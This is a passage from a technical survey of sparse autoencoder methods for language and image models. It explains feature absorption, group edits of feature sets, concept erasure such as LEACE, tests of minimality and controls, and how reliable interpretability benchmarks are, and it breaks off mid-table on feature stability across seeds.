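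But if 80 texts are about dogs and only 20 are about animals in general, the norm penalty is also lower with absorption (17.1) than without it (18.9). Jin and colleagues derive a condition that depends on this balance and report that it held for 88% of 4,555 absorbed pairs. The weight $\rho_i^2$ further discourages absorption. It is zero for separate animal and dog directions at right angles, so they incur no penalty, and 0.5 for the overlapping directions in dictionary B.

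These results are for Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 65,536 features with 100 active per token. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions without considering how active the features are.

| | Absorption | Average similarity to the closest feature | Match to original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.10 | 0.962 |
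| BatchTopK with C²R | 6.6% | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.19 | 0.960 |

C²R reduced absorption by about two-thirds without worsening reconstruction, though its lead over OrtSAE is within the margin of error. Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best of the methods that preserve reconstruction. That excludes Matryoshka, whose reconstruction was 0.002 worse on this scale, a loss that someone who mainly wants whole parent features might reasonably accept. Splitting was already rare and fell only from 1.10 to 1.04 features per letter.

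The results also depend on the model. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 14.7% in the ordinary SAE to 4.1% with C²R and 3.5% with Matryoshka. On Qwen3 8B, it was already below 1% in the ordinary SAE.

Doubling the penalty's weight reduced absorption further but made reconstruction noticeably worse. The penalty may also push apart distinct concepts that happen to have similar directions, and it has little effect on absorption between features whose directions hardly overlap. For example, the "short" feature and the direction for words that start with S have a cosine similarity of 0.12, so the penalty would weight that pair by only 0.014.

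### Consistent features across an image

A dog in a photograph usually covers many neighboring patches, but shuffling all the patches would not change an ordinary SAE's loss. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this is why features for objects often have holes, with one feature active on part of the dog and another on the patch beside it.

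Their Spatial-SAE gives patch $i$ two lists of strengths, $s_i$ for content it shares with its neighbors and $r_i$ for local details such as edges. It rebuilds the activation from their sum. Besides the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalties, the loss contains

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i\sim j}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2 + \kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2 - \sum_{i\sim j}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big],$$

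where $i\sim j$ means that two patches are neighbors, $\mu$ sets the weight, and $\kappa$ is large enough to keep the last two terms from falling below zero together. The first term makes it costly for neighbors to differ in shared content, and the others favor local details that do differ. If a dog covers four patches in a row, dog strengths of 1, 1, 1, 1 add nothing to the first term, while 1, 0, 1, 1 add 2. An ordinary sparsity penalty would prefer the row with the hole.

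The encoder estimates the shared content of a patch only from its neighbors, then represents what remains with a second, local set of features. The local set is necessary because a large $\mu$ or a poor estimate could erase small objects.

Mencattini and colleagues compared four types of SAE with and without the spatial design, using DINOv2, a model that turns images into activations. For each labeled class of object or region, they compared the best single feature with a linear probe. For the TopK type, the feature's F1 score was 57.5% of the probe's in the ordinary SAE and 65.4% in the spatial one. In all four types, features also followed the boundaries of labeled regions more closely with the spatial design.

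On artificial images with known concepts, the spatial versions of TopK and BatchTopK recovered the concepts better than the non-spatial versions in all 300 settings, and the spatial version of ReLU did so in about 85%. The images had the kind of spatial structure that the method assumes, though they did not follow its model exactly. All three spatial versions had worse reconstruction in every setting, but the spatial version of JumpReLU improved both concept recovery and reconstruction.

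For DINOv2, reconstruction was substantially worse than with an ordinary TopK SAE, which explained 0.11 more of the variance for content that changes slowly across an image and 0.37 more for fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mostly lie in the slowly changing part. That is plausible for grass or a ceiling, but less so for an eye or a small sign, which may lie largely in the reconstruction error that feature edits cannot change.

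### Evidence from edits

Only some of these designs have results from changing activations and measuring what happens:

| Design | Edits | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Removing concepts and unwanted cues | Absorption, probing |
| Tree SAE | None | Absorption, splitting, parent-child scores |
| SASA | Adding and removing months and weekdays | Absorption, identifying family members |
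| Group crosscoder | None | Plots of feature families |
| C²R | Removing unwanted cues, changing one attribute of an entity | Absorption, splitting |
| Spatial-SAE | None | Agreement with labeled image regions |

Jin and colleagues used two benchmarks that ablate chosen features and measure the effect with classifiers. The first removes an unwanted cue, much like the gender cue in the doctor-and-nurse example. Matryoshka scored 0.117, C²R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035, where higher is better. The second tests whether an edit affects the intended concept more than others, and it ranked the methods in the same order, with scores from 0.037 down to 0.005. The lower a method's absorption rate, the higher it scored on both benchmarks. This suggests that whole parent features help with editing, and that hedging does not cancel the benefit of Matryoshka training on these tasks. But both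 benchmarks measure a classifier's predictions rather than the text the model writes.

A third test changes one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and checks that others, such as its language, stay the same. C²R did only about as well as ordinary BatchTopK on this test, even though it had much less absorption. Reducing absorption for first letters therefore does not reliably make edits more specific.

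Dalili and Mahdavi used SASA groups to change Mistral 7B's predictions. They found the group that best separated month names from other words, then removed the part of the activation in that group's subspace. In prompts that called for a month name, this reduced the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%. The same edit for weekdays reduced their probability from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other groups or random subspaces had almost no effect. In prompts where months were unlikely, adding the month group's steering vector at double strength raised their probability from 5.6% to 78.7%.

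The effects are large, and the controls show that they depend on the chosen group. But nearly half of the original probability remained after removal, so one group did not contain everything the model used. The experiment also did not include a comparison with a set of ordinary SAE features chosen after training, so it does not show whether building the group into training makes the edit better.

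## Applying one edit to a whole group

The same group of features can be edited in several ways, and the results can be quite different. For example, given an animal feature, a dog feature and a bird feature, one can turn all three off, remove every direction they span, or remove only what they have in common.

In the toy dictionary B from earlier, for example, the directions are $(1,0,0)$ for animal, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ for dog and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ for bird. Only the dog feature is active on text about dogs, with a strength of 1.41.

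### Several edits to the same features

Group ablation subtracts what each member of the group $G$ contributes:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i\in G} z_i d_i.$$

It leaves an input alone if no member is active on it. Projecting out the group's subspace instead removes everything that any combination of the directions can represent, even if every member is inactive:

$$h' = h - D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top h,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the members' directions. The factor $(D^\top D)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between them. Without it, projecting the animal and dog directions out of dog text would subtract $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, removing the animal part twice and leaving $(-1,0,0)$.

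If $u$ is a direction of length 1 that the members share, an edit can remove only that:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

A narrower version removes $u$ only from the members' contributions, by subtracting $\sum_{i\in G} z_i(u^\top d_i)\,u$. This could take "Germany" out of the Einstein feature without changing what other features contribute to the Germany direction.

Adding a group changes $h$ to $h' = h + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength for member $i$. A swap ablates one group and adds another.

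| Edit | Text about dogs, $(1,1,0)$ | Text about birds, $(1,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the animal feature | $(1,1,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ |
| Ablate the animal and dog features | $(0,0,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ |
| Project out the subspace of the animal and dog features | $(0,0,0)$ | $(0,0,1)$ |
| Ablate all three features | $(0,0,0)$ | $(0,0,0)$ |
| Project out the shared animal direction | $(0,1,0)$ | $(0,0,1)$ |
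| Add all three directions at strength 1 | $(3.41, 1.71, 0.71)$ | $(3.41, 0.71, 1.71)$ |

Ablating the animal feature does nothing, because it is inactive on both kinds of text. Ablating all three features removes "dog" along with "animal". Only projecting out the shared direction removes "animal" and keeps "dog". This leaves the activation $(0,1,0)$, which no ordinary text has because every dog is an animal, so it is hard to predict how a model would respond.

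To remove "dog" and keep "animal" instead, we subtract the part of the dog feature perpendicular to $u$, which is $z_{\text{dog}}\big(d_{\text{dog}} - (u^\top d_{\text{dog}})u\big)$. Here that part is $(0,1,0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1,0,0)$.

Adding all three directions changes the activation by $(2.41, 0.71, 0.71)$. This raises the animal component far more than intended and adds a bird component even when the text is about dogs. Adding the animal direction alone would have been enough, as O'Neill and colleagues' results with feature families suggested.

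### Finding the shared direction

In a real dictionary, nobody knows $u$ in advance, and averaging the members' directions may not recover it. In dictionary B, the average is proportional to $(1, 0.29, 0.29)$. Projecting it out of dog text gives $(-0.10, 0.68, -0.32)$, which removes about a third of the dog part and makes the bird part negative.

Examples are a better guide. The difference-in-means direction is

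$$s = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept absent}],$$

using the kind of matched examples described earlier for "animal". If $n$ equally common species each have their own direction, at right angles to the rest, $s$ is the animal direction plus $1/n$ of each species' direction. The unwanted part has length $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.71 for two species and 0.22 for twenty.

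### Choosing the strengths

Ablation sets each feature to zero, which is a normal value for a feature that is usually inactive. For a feature that is active on much of the text, an average value may disturb the model less, but the effect depends on which texts are averaged. In the toy example, the dog feature's average strength across all the text is 0.57. Setting it to that value everywhere would turn bird text into $(1.4, 0.4, 1)$, making it partly about dogs. Averaging over only the matched examples without dogs avoids this because it gives zero.

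A strength of 5 may be ordinary for one feature and extreme for another, so researchers who strengthen a group often scale the strength to each feature's usual range. Deng and colleagues raised each feature by a fixed share of the highest strength it had reached on the prompts they used to find the groups. This takes only one setting for the whole group, but each maximum comes from a single token and can be unrepresentative. A feature's average strength on examples of the wanted concept is less sensitive to outliers.

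The size of the whole edit also depends on how much the directions overlap. For $n$ directions of length 1, each added at strength $\alpha$, the total change has length

$$\alpha\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c},$$

where $c$ is their average cosine similarity. With 36 features, that is $6\alpha$ if they are at right angles and about $17\alpha$ if $c$ is 0.2. A strength that works for one feature can therefore be far too high for a group.

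### What to do with the reconstruction error

The formulas above keep the SAE's reconstruction error, while replacing the activation with the decoder's output would discard it. Suppose an SAE reconstructs dog text as $(0.9,0.9,0)$, leaving an error of $(0.1,0.1,0)$. Ablating the dog feature gives $(0.1,0.1,0)$ if the error is kept and $(0,0,0)$ if it is discarded. Discarding the error also affects text that has nothing to do with dogs, though it seems to remove the dog concept more thoroughly here.

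*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict a large part of this error. The error is therefore not just noise, and it may contain some information about the concept as well as information the model needs for other things.

Deng and colleagues used the decoder's output at each layer, which leaves out the reconstruction error, so some of the changes they attributed to ablating a group may have come from losing that error. Their comparison between groups and single features is less affected if both used the same procedure. Hoang and colleagues added the error back when they ablated groups, but they measured the effects of single features by comparing the decoder's output with and without the feature. This isolates the feature's effect, but in a model already running on imperfect activations.

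Discarding the error makes sense in one test, which keeps only the features most relevant to a concept and sets all the others to zero. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) describes this test on a model that interprets breast-cancer images. It checks whether the group is sufficient for the model's prediction, while ablation checks whether the group is necessary. If the error stays in, the prediction might rely on the error instead of the group.

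### Editing several layers at once

Because a concept's features can be spread over several layers, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues edited all the features they found for a language together (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025). They searched the sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. A feature qualified if it was active on more than 10% of one language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, but less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified across 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers.

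At each layer, the edit was

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i\in G} z_i^{\max} d_i,$$

where $z_i^{\max}$ is the highest strength of feature $i$ in the multilingual text. One value of $\alpha$ therefore controls the whole group, scaled to each feature's range. Since features for the same language are often active together, strengthening them jointly is closer to what happens naturally than it would be for, say, all the days of the week.

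Setting $\alpha = -0.2$ made the model worse at predicting text in the target language and had fairly little effect on most other languages. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ hardly changed predictions in the target language but could make predictions in other languages much worse. English was an exception, perhaps because the dictionary splits it into more specialized features.

Andrylie and colleagues also had the model write text without a prompt. Larger positive values of $\alpha$ made it write in the target language more often but made more of the text incoherent. Each layer passes its edited activation to the next, so additions can accumulate. Adding the same direction at strength 0.2 in ten layers could change a later activation by 2, not counting any changes the edits cause in the layers' own outputs. The experiment did not compare editing all layers with editing only the best one, so it doesn't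 show how many layers an edit needs.

Editing features in several layers doesn't guarantee that a concept is completely removed either. In one example, Deng and colleagues asked for China's language while ablating the language group and strengthening the currency group. "Yuan" became the most likely answer, at 12%, but "Chinese" still had a probability of 5.9%.

### Edits that need no dictionary

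Difference-in-means requires only labeled examples, so it is a useful baseline for any group of SAE features. In a literature review, Ostermann and colleagues rate steering with difference-in-means as commonly reliable and requiring little data and computing. They rate steering with learned dictionaries as less consistently reliable and requiring more data and computing. They rate both methods as specific. These ratings are judgments across many different experiments, not results from a direct comparison.

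Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the usual edits in one formula, with $s$ scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - \beta\,(s^\top h)\,s.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ projects out the direction. Setting $\beta = 2$ reflects the activation, so a positive amount of the concept becomes an equal negative amount. For the animal direction, this turns dog text into $(-1,1,0)$, but text without animals has an animal part of 0. Reflecting about the midpoint, 0.5, would fix this by turning 1 into 0.

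A stronger edit isn't always more effective. When Gaintseva and colleagues used this formula to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B, increasing $\beta$ from 3 to 5 raised the toxicity score from 0.369 to 0.380, compared with 0.371 without any edit. The same increase lowered the score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.45 to 3.11 out of 10.

### LEACE

Projecting out $s$ ignores correlations between different parts of the activation. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, takes them into account. Its formula in *LEACE* (2023) is

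$$h' = h - W^+ P\, W (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions, without correlations. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that vary with the concept, and $W^+$ undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one whitened direction. The formula then simplifies, if the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ can be inverted, to

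$$h' = h - \frac{s^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{s^\top \Sigma^{-1}s}\,s.$$

LEACE thus subtracts a multiple of the difference-in-means direction, and the size of that multiple also depends on the rest of the activation. Suppose each activation has two numbers, $s$ lies entirely along the first, and the first tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of the second, whether or not the concept is present. If an activation is 3 above average on the first number and 2 above on the second, ordinary projection removes all 3. LEACE removes only 2, because the second number predicts the other 1. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE reduces to ordinary projection when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

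After LEACE, activations with and without the concept have the same mean. Under any convex loss, such as the logistic regression loss, no linear predictor of the concept can then do better than the best one that ignores the activation. This is because a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if each activation were replaced by its class mean, and equal means can't distinguish the classes. Ordinary projection along $s$ gives the same guarantee, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

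*LEACE* removes part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. An edit at one layer changes the activations at the next, so the procedure fits the edits in order, each on activations already changed by the previous ones. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations raised it to 3.24, so relying on that method alone would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

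### One-way and two-way swaps

Gaintseva and colleagues extend LEACE to swaps. Their first version reverses the relationship between the activation and the concept, so it turns horses into motorcycles and motorcycles into horses. *MidSteer*, a one-way version, estimates how much of the source concept is in the activation, as LEACE does, then subtracts that much of the source direction and adds the same amount of the target direction.

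They compared these edits on SDXL, an image generator, using a score for how well the pictures match the word "motorcycle":

| Edit | Prompts for horses | Prompts for motorcycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Reflection along the difference in means | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| Two-way LEACE swap | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| *MidSteer* | 68.7 | 70.7 |

All three turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only the one-way swap left motorcycles unchanged. The same problem can arise with groups of SAE features. If an edit always subtracts the dog group's directions and adds the cat group's, it will also alter text that was already about cats. Scaling the edit by how active the dog features are avoids this.

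### A concept can survive where no linear classifier finds it

The toy example shows how little the linear guarantee rules out. Suppose half of all text has no animals and the activation $(0,0,0)$. Of the rest, 40% is about dogs, 40% about birds and 20% about animals in general. The difference in means is $(1, 0.4, 0.4)$, and LEACE has this effect:

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No animals | $(0,0,0)$ | $(0.5, 0.2, 0.2)$ |
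| Animals in general | $(1,0,0)$ | $(0.5, -0.2, -0.2)$ |
| Dogs | $(1,1,0)$ | $(0.5, 0.8, -0.2)$ |
| Birds | $(1,0,1)$ | $(0.5, -0.2, 0.8)$ |

Text with animals and text without them now both average $(0.5, 0.2, 0.2)$, so the guarantee holds. But the second number is below 0 or above 0.5 exactly when the text has animals, so it is enough to classify every text correctly. Two ReLUs can compute this classification, and the later layers of a language model contain thousands of nonlinear units.

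Even a single cutoff does better than chance, since predicting "animal" whenever the second number is below 0 is right for 80% of texts. This doesn't contradict the proof, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that equal means don't force every linear score to have an AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 50%.

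Equal means overall can also hide differences within a category. *LEACE* describes removing gender from the activations that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. With an existing profession classifier, the typical gap between men and women in the share of people in a profession whom it correctly identified then fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the average for men and women can be the same overall but differ among nurses.

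Probes can also mislead about which layers matter. In BERT, linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers, but removing that information from one layer at a time did the most damage at layer 11. Later layers may rebuild the concept after an edit at one layer, using other tokens or information that LEACE left behind.

Stronger erasure is possible, but it removes more of the activation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that aims to hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers too, and finds that the concept becomes harder to recover as the edit keeps fewer dimensions. LEACE's developers suspect that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier and still preserve the rest of the activation without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

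## Testing whether the group is the right one

If no practical edit can hide a concept from every classifier, a feature group has to meet a more limited standard. The specification supplies one, since it lists what should change and what should stay the same. A group for "dog" should pass four tests:

- Completeness: the concept changes wherever it occurs.
- Specificity: everything on the list to preserve stays as it was.
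- Minimality: leaving out any one member makes the edit worse.
- Stability: the group works on new prompts, and repeating the procedure on a dictionary trained from another random seed (the number that fixes its random starting point) gives a group with the same effect.

A group of features can score well on average and still be incomplete. An edit that works on 97 of 100 dog sentences may fail on all three that mention dachshunds, so each kind of dog needs its own score. The choice of prompt can matter just as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B in which the F1 score improved by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

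### Features that matter only together

An obvious way to test minimality is to ablate each member alone and drop those that have no effect. This can discard the most important features. Here are some invented numbers:

| Ablated features | Texts that still mention dogs | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 |
| Dog feature A | 89% | 1 |
| Dog feature B | 88% | 2 |
| Visits to the vet | 80% | 10 |
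| Leads and collars | 82% | 8 |
| Vet and leads | 73% | 17 |
| A and B | 15% | 75 |

A one-at-a-time ranking would choose the vet and leads features, and miss the pair that nearly removes dogs. The interaction between two features is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B = 75 - 1 - 2 = 72.$$

For vet and leads it is $17 - 10 - 8 = -1$, so their effects more or less add up.

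Numbers like these could arise if the model writes about dogs whenever the total dog signal is above 3, and A and B each supply 4. Removing either leaves 4, which is still enough. The gradient for each feature would also be zero, because a small change to a total of 8 has no effect on the output.

The better way to test whether the group is minimal is to edit all its features together and then restore one. Restoring A raises the share of texts about dogs from 15% to 88%, and restoring B raises it to 89%, so both features belong in the group.

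The opposite case is a model that mentions dogs only when two features are both active. Ablating either feature stops the mentions of dogs, and ablating both adds nothing. Ranking features by the effect of ablating each one alone would put both at the top, although the group needs only one. It should include the one whose ablation has fewer side effects.

Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 300 candidate features make 44,850 pairs. A method that needs less computation is to start with a large group that works and remove features one at a time, as long as the edit keeps its effect. This keeps A and B, but the result can depend on the order of removal when several smaller groups would work.

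### Matching the controls

A large effect is weak evidence for a group if a comparable edit to other features would have done the same. The basic control is a random group with the same number of features, in the same layers and with similar frequencies of activity. It should also change the activation by the same amount. If the chosen group adds $\Delta_G$ on some token and the random group adds $\Delta_R$, the matched control adds

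$$\frac{\lVert\Delta_G\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_R\rVert}\,\Delta_R.$$

Most random features have little influence on any particular answer, so a chosen group can outperform them fairly easily. Comparing the group with other, equally influential features is a harder test, which Birardi and Paulo's labeled groups passed easily on state capitals.

The remaining control is to compare the group with a method that doesn't need one, such as prompting, difference-in-means or the best single feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in. On it, difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied directly to activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Still, the direct method is the better first choice for anyone who only wants to control the output language.

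### Changing a robot's goal

*Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) used several of these controls on $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that operates a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the instruction is to pick up the bowl on the stove, and a second bowl is on a wooden cabinet. The researchers left the instruction alone and edited the activation at the word "stove", setting the 16 features most selective for "stove" to zero and the 16 most selective for "wooden cabinet" to their usual strengths.

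This robot's behavior often doesn't depend on its instructions. In one set of tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction. The researchers therefore used only scenes where it seldom succeeded without an instruction.

They first ablated single features in the model's first layer: 32 features for the goal words and 8 random ones. In 39 of the 40 ablations, the robot still completed its original task at least 80% of the time. The exception was a stove-related feature that was also active on the camera images. Ablating it everywhere reduced success in the stove scene to below 20%. The robot still succeeded in 9 of 10 runs when they ablated it only at the word, and in 6 of 10 when they did so only at the camera tokens. This looks like an interaction between two places where the model stores the same information, though ten runs per condition is not many.

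Swapping whole sets of features in the same layer often changed the robot's goal. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the robot completed the new task. The random control still turned off the old word's features but used 16 random features in place of the new word's 16, with three different random draws.

| Old goal → new goal | BatchTopK, 16 features per word | BatchTopK, up to 64 | BatchTopK, random | Matryoshka, 16 features per word | Matryoshka, up to 64 | Matryoshka, random |
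|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove → cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0–5 |
| Cabinet → stove | 8 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 8 | 1–15 |
| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 | 13 | 19 | 0–15 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 | 13 | 8 | 11–13 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 | 15 | 7 | 4–7 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 | 10 | 9 | 10–17 |

The BatchTopK swap from stove to cabinet is convincing because it worked in all 20 runs and the random sets never did. But it doesn't fairly compare groups with single features, because the single-feature tests only removed a feature, while the swap also added features for a new goal. Turning off the old word's features without adding the new word's features changed the goal in at most 1 of 20 runs in five of the six scenes. A fairer test would swap one "stove" feature for one "cabinet" feature.

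Larger groups were often worse, and the best size varied even between the two bowl scenes, which are mirror images. So a size that works for one edit may not work for the next.

The random sets that succeeded in up to 17 of 20 runs came from the Matryoshka SAE. The control matched the number of features and their target strengths, but not the size of the change they produced. In the Matryoshka SAE's first layer, the random edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the real difference between the two words. An edit that large could easily overwhelm the word "butter". It is less clear why the robot then went for the tomato sauce so often. In that scene, the chosen Matryoshka features did no better than random ones, so there is no evidence that the choice of features mattered.

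Simpler methods than swapping features also worked. Replacing the whole activation at the goal word with the one from the other instruction changed the goal in all 10 runs in each of the two bowl scenes. Adding the average difference between the two words' activations worked in 5 to 9 of 10 runs, and adding twice that difference worked in 8 to 10. Random vectors of the same length never worked, but the feature swaps had no such size-matched control.

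### What the benchmarks measure

#### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity and leave its other attributes alone. For example, one edit replaces Paris's value with Tokyo's in the part of the activation that is supposed to represent a city's continent. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and holds back some entities or prompt templates for testing.

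Its Cause score is the share of edits that produce the intended new value. Its Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answers stay the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

An edit that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, or 50% overall. On Llama 2 7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on new entities, no better than leaving the model alone. The SAE's reconstruction error may be partly responsible. The best method scored 60.1%. It learns a subspace by training directly on such swaps, with a penalty for changing the other attributes.

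Larger feature sets generally changed the target attribute more reliably (higher Cause) but also disturbed other attributes more (lower Iso). None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The model may not keep these attributes apart, in which case no group of features would pass the test. The benchmark also counts an edit as a failure if changing Paris's country to Japan changes its continent to Asia, although someone who wants the model's facts to stay consistent would want both to change.

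More recent SAEs score higher. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 for one set of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across five training seeds. This average can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures, which are for a different model.

#### Targeted probe perturbation

*SAEBench* (2025) is a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Its targeted probe perturbation test trains a probe for each class in a category, such as each profession. It then ablates the features whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy, such as the probe for nurses, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the others'. This tests specificity only among related classes, and it measures probe accuracy rather than changes in what the model writes.

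*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop using this test to evaluate SAEs. Chanin ran the test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 ablated features, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 ablated features, scores fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

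He found similar problems with a test that removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. Jin and colleagues' evidence that whole parent features help with editing came from these two kinds of test, so it now looks weaker.

RAVEL's overall score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over repeated runs on one SAE. The standard deviation across retrained SAEs was 0.009, so a small lead for one SAE design may still come from chance variation in training. The two tests can also disagree. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), extra training of TopK SAEs tended to improve targeted probe perturbation scores and worsen RAVEL scores.

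#### MIB

One of the two parts of the benchmark in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests whether a set of features represents a particular variable in a task. Here too, a subspace trained on swaps did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's individual neurons.

The other part tests whether a set of components and connections is enough for a task. It keeps the chosen set $\mathcal C$ and gives everything else the values from a prompt with a different answer. Its measure of faithfulness is

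$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct answer over the other prompt's answer, $\mathcal N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the empty set. If the lead is 8 for the whole model, $-8$ for the empty set and 4 for the chosen set, then $f = 12/16 = 0.75$. The benchmark repeats this for sets that contain from 0.1% to 50% of the model. A small set that already has $f$ close to 1 is both nearly complete and fairly minimal. The same curve would be useful for feature groups.

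*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. When the task was to work out which of two people receives something, the best sets for GPT-2 had an average distance from full faithfulness of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random sets. But one of the methods that reached 0.02 had a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where an older method had 0.09. The one team that entered the part on representing variables made substantial gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear methods.

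#### AxBench

AxBench, the source of the earlier scores for filtered SAE features, grades only text that a method has steered toward a concept, so it would not show whether an edit for dogs had also changed what the model writes about wolves.

The latest scores come from methods trained for each concept. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA, which learns a small change to the weights, averaged 0.914 on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, and a simpler trained adapter averaged 0.867. The AxBench paper originally concluded that simple baselines outperform SAEs, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform those baselines. The ranking probably depends a lot on how researchers choose the features and the steering strength.

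### Training the dictionary again

Training a dictionary twice on the same activations can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all of them, and 10% in almost none.

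The unstable features matter less individually. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers compared removing a set of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

Allowing more active features made SAEs less stable, with the unstable share rising from 5% at 32 active features to 12% at 80. Peng and colleagues found that allowing more may bring back a missing parent feature, but these figures suggest that it can also make the dictionary less repeatable.

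#### The same subspace with different features

Although the unstable features rarely reappeared, the subspaces they spanned were very similar from one SAE to another. For example, suppose the days of the week form a ring, which one SAE represents with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from the closest one in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the features match. But both sets span the same plane, so projecting out that plane is the same edit in both.

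The researchers reproduced this on artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to one plane. When the researchers retrained the SAE, nearly all the features in general positions reappeared, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This is encouraging for edits to whole subspaces, but the evidence from GPT-2 concerns very large ones. The unstable features together spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. The plane for one small group may not recur even though a region this large does.

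#### Whether the effect carries over

Similar directions don't guarantee similar edits, because two features can add the same direction on different inputs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore has a stricter measure, which requires the encoder directions to match as well. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests the effects directly, using DINOv2 and another image model, SigLIP. He paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in an SAE from another seed, ablated each of them separately, and compared the changes in the model's final output:

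$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the change from ablating the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25.

| | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
|---|---|
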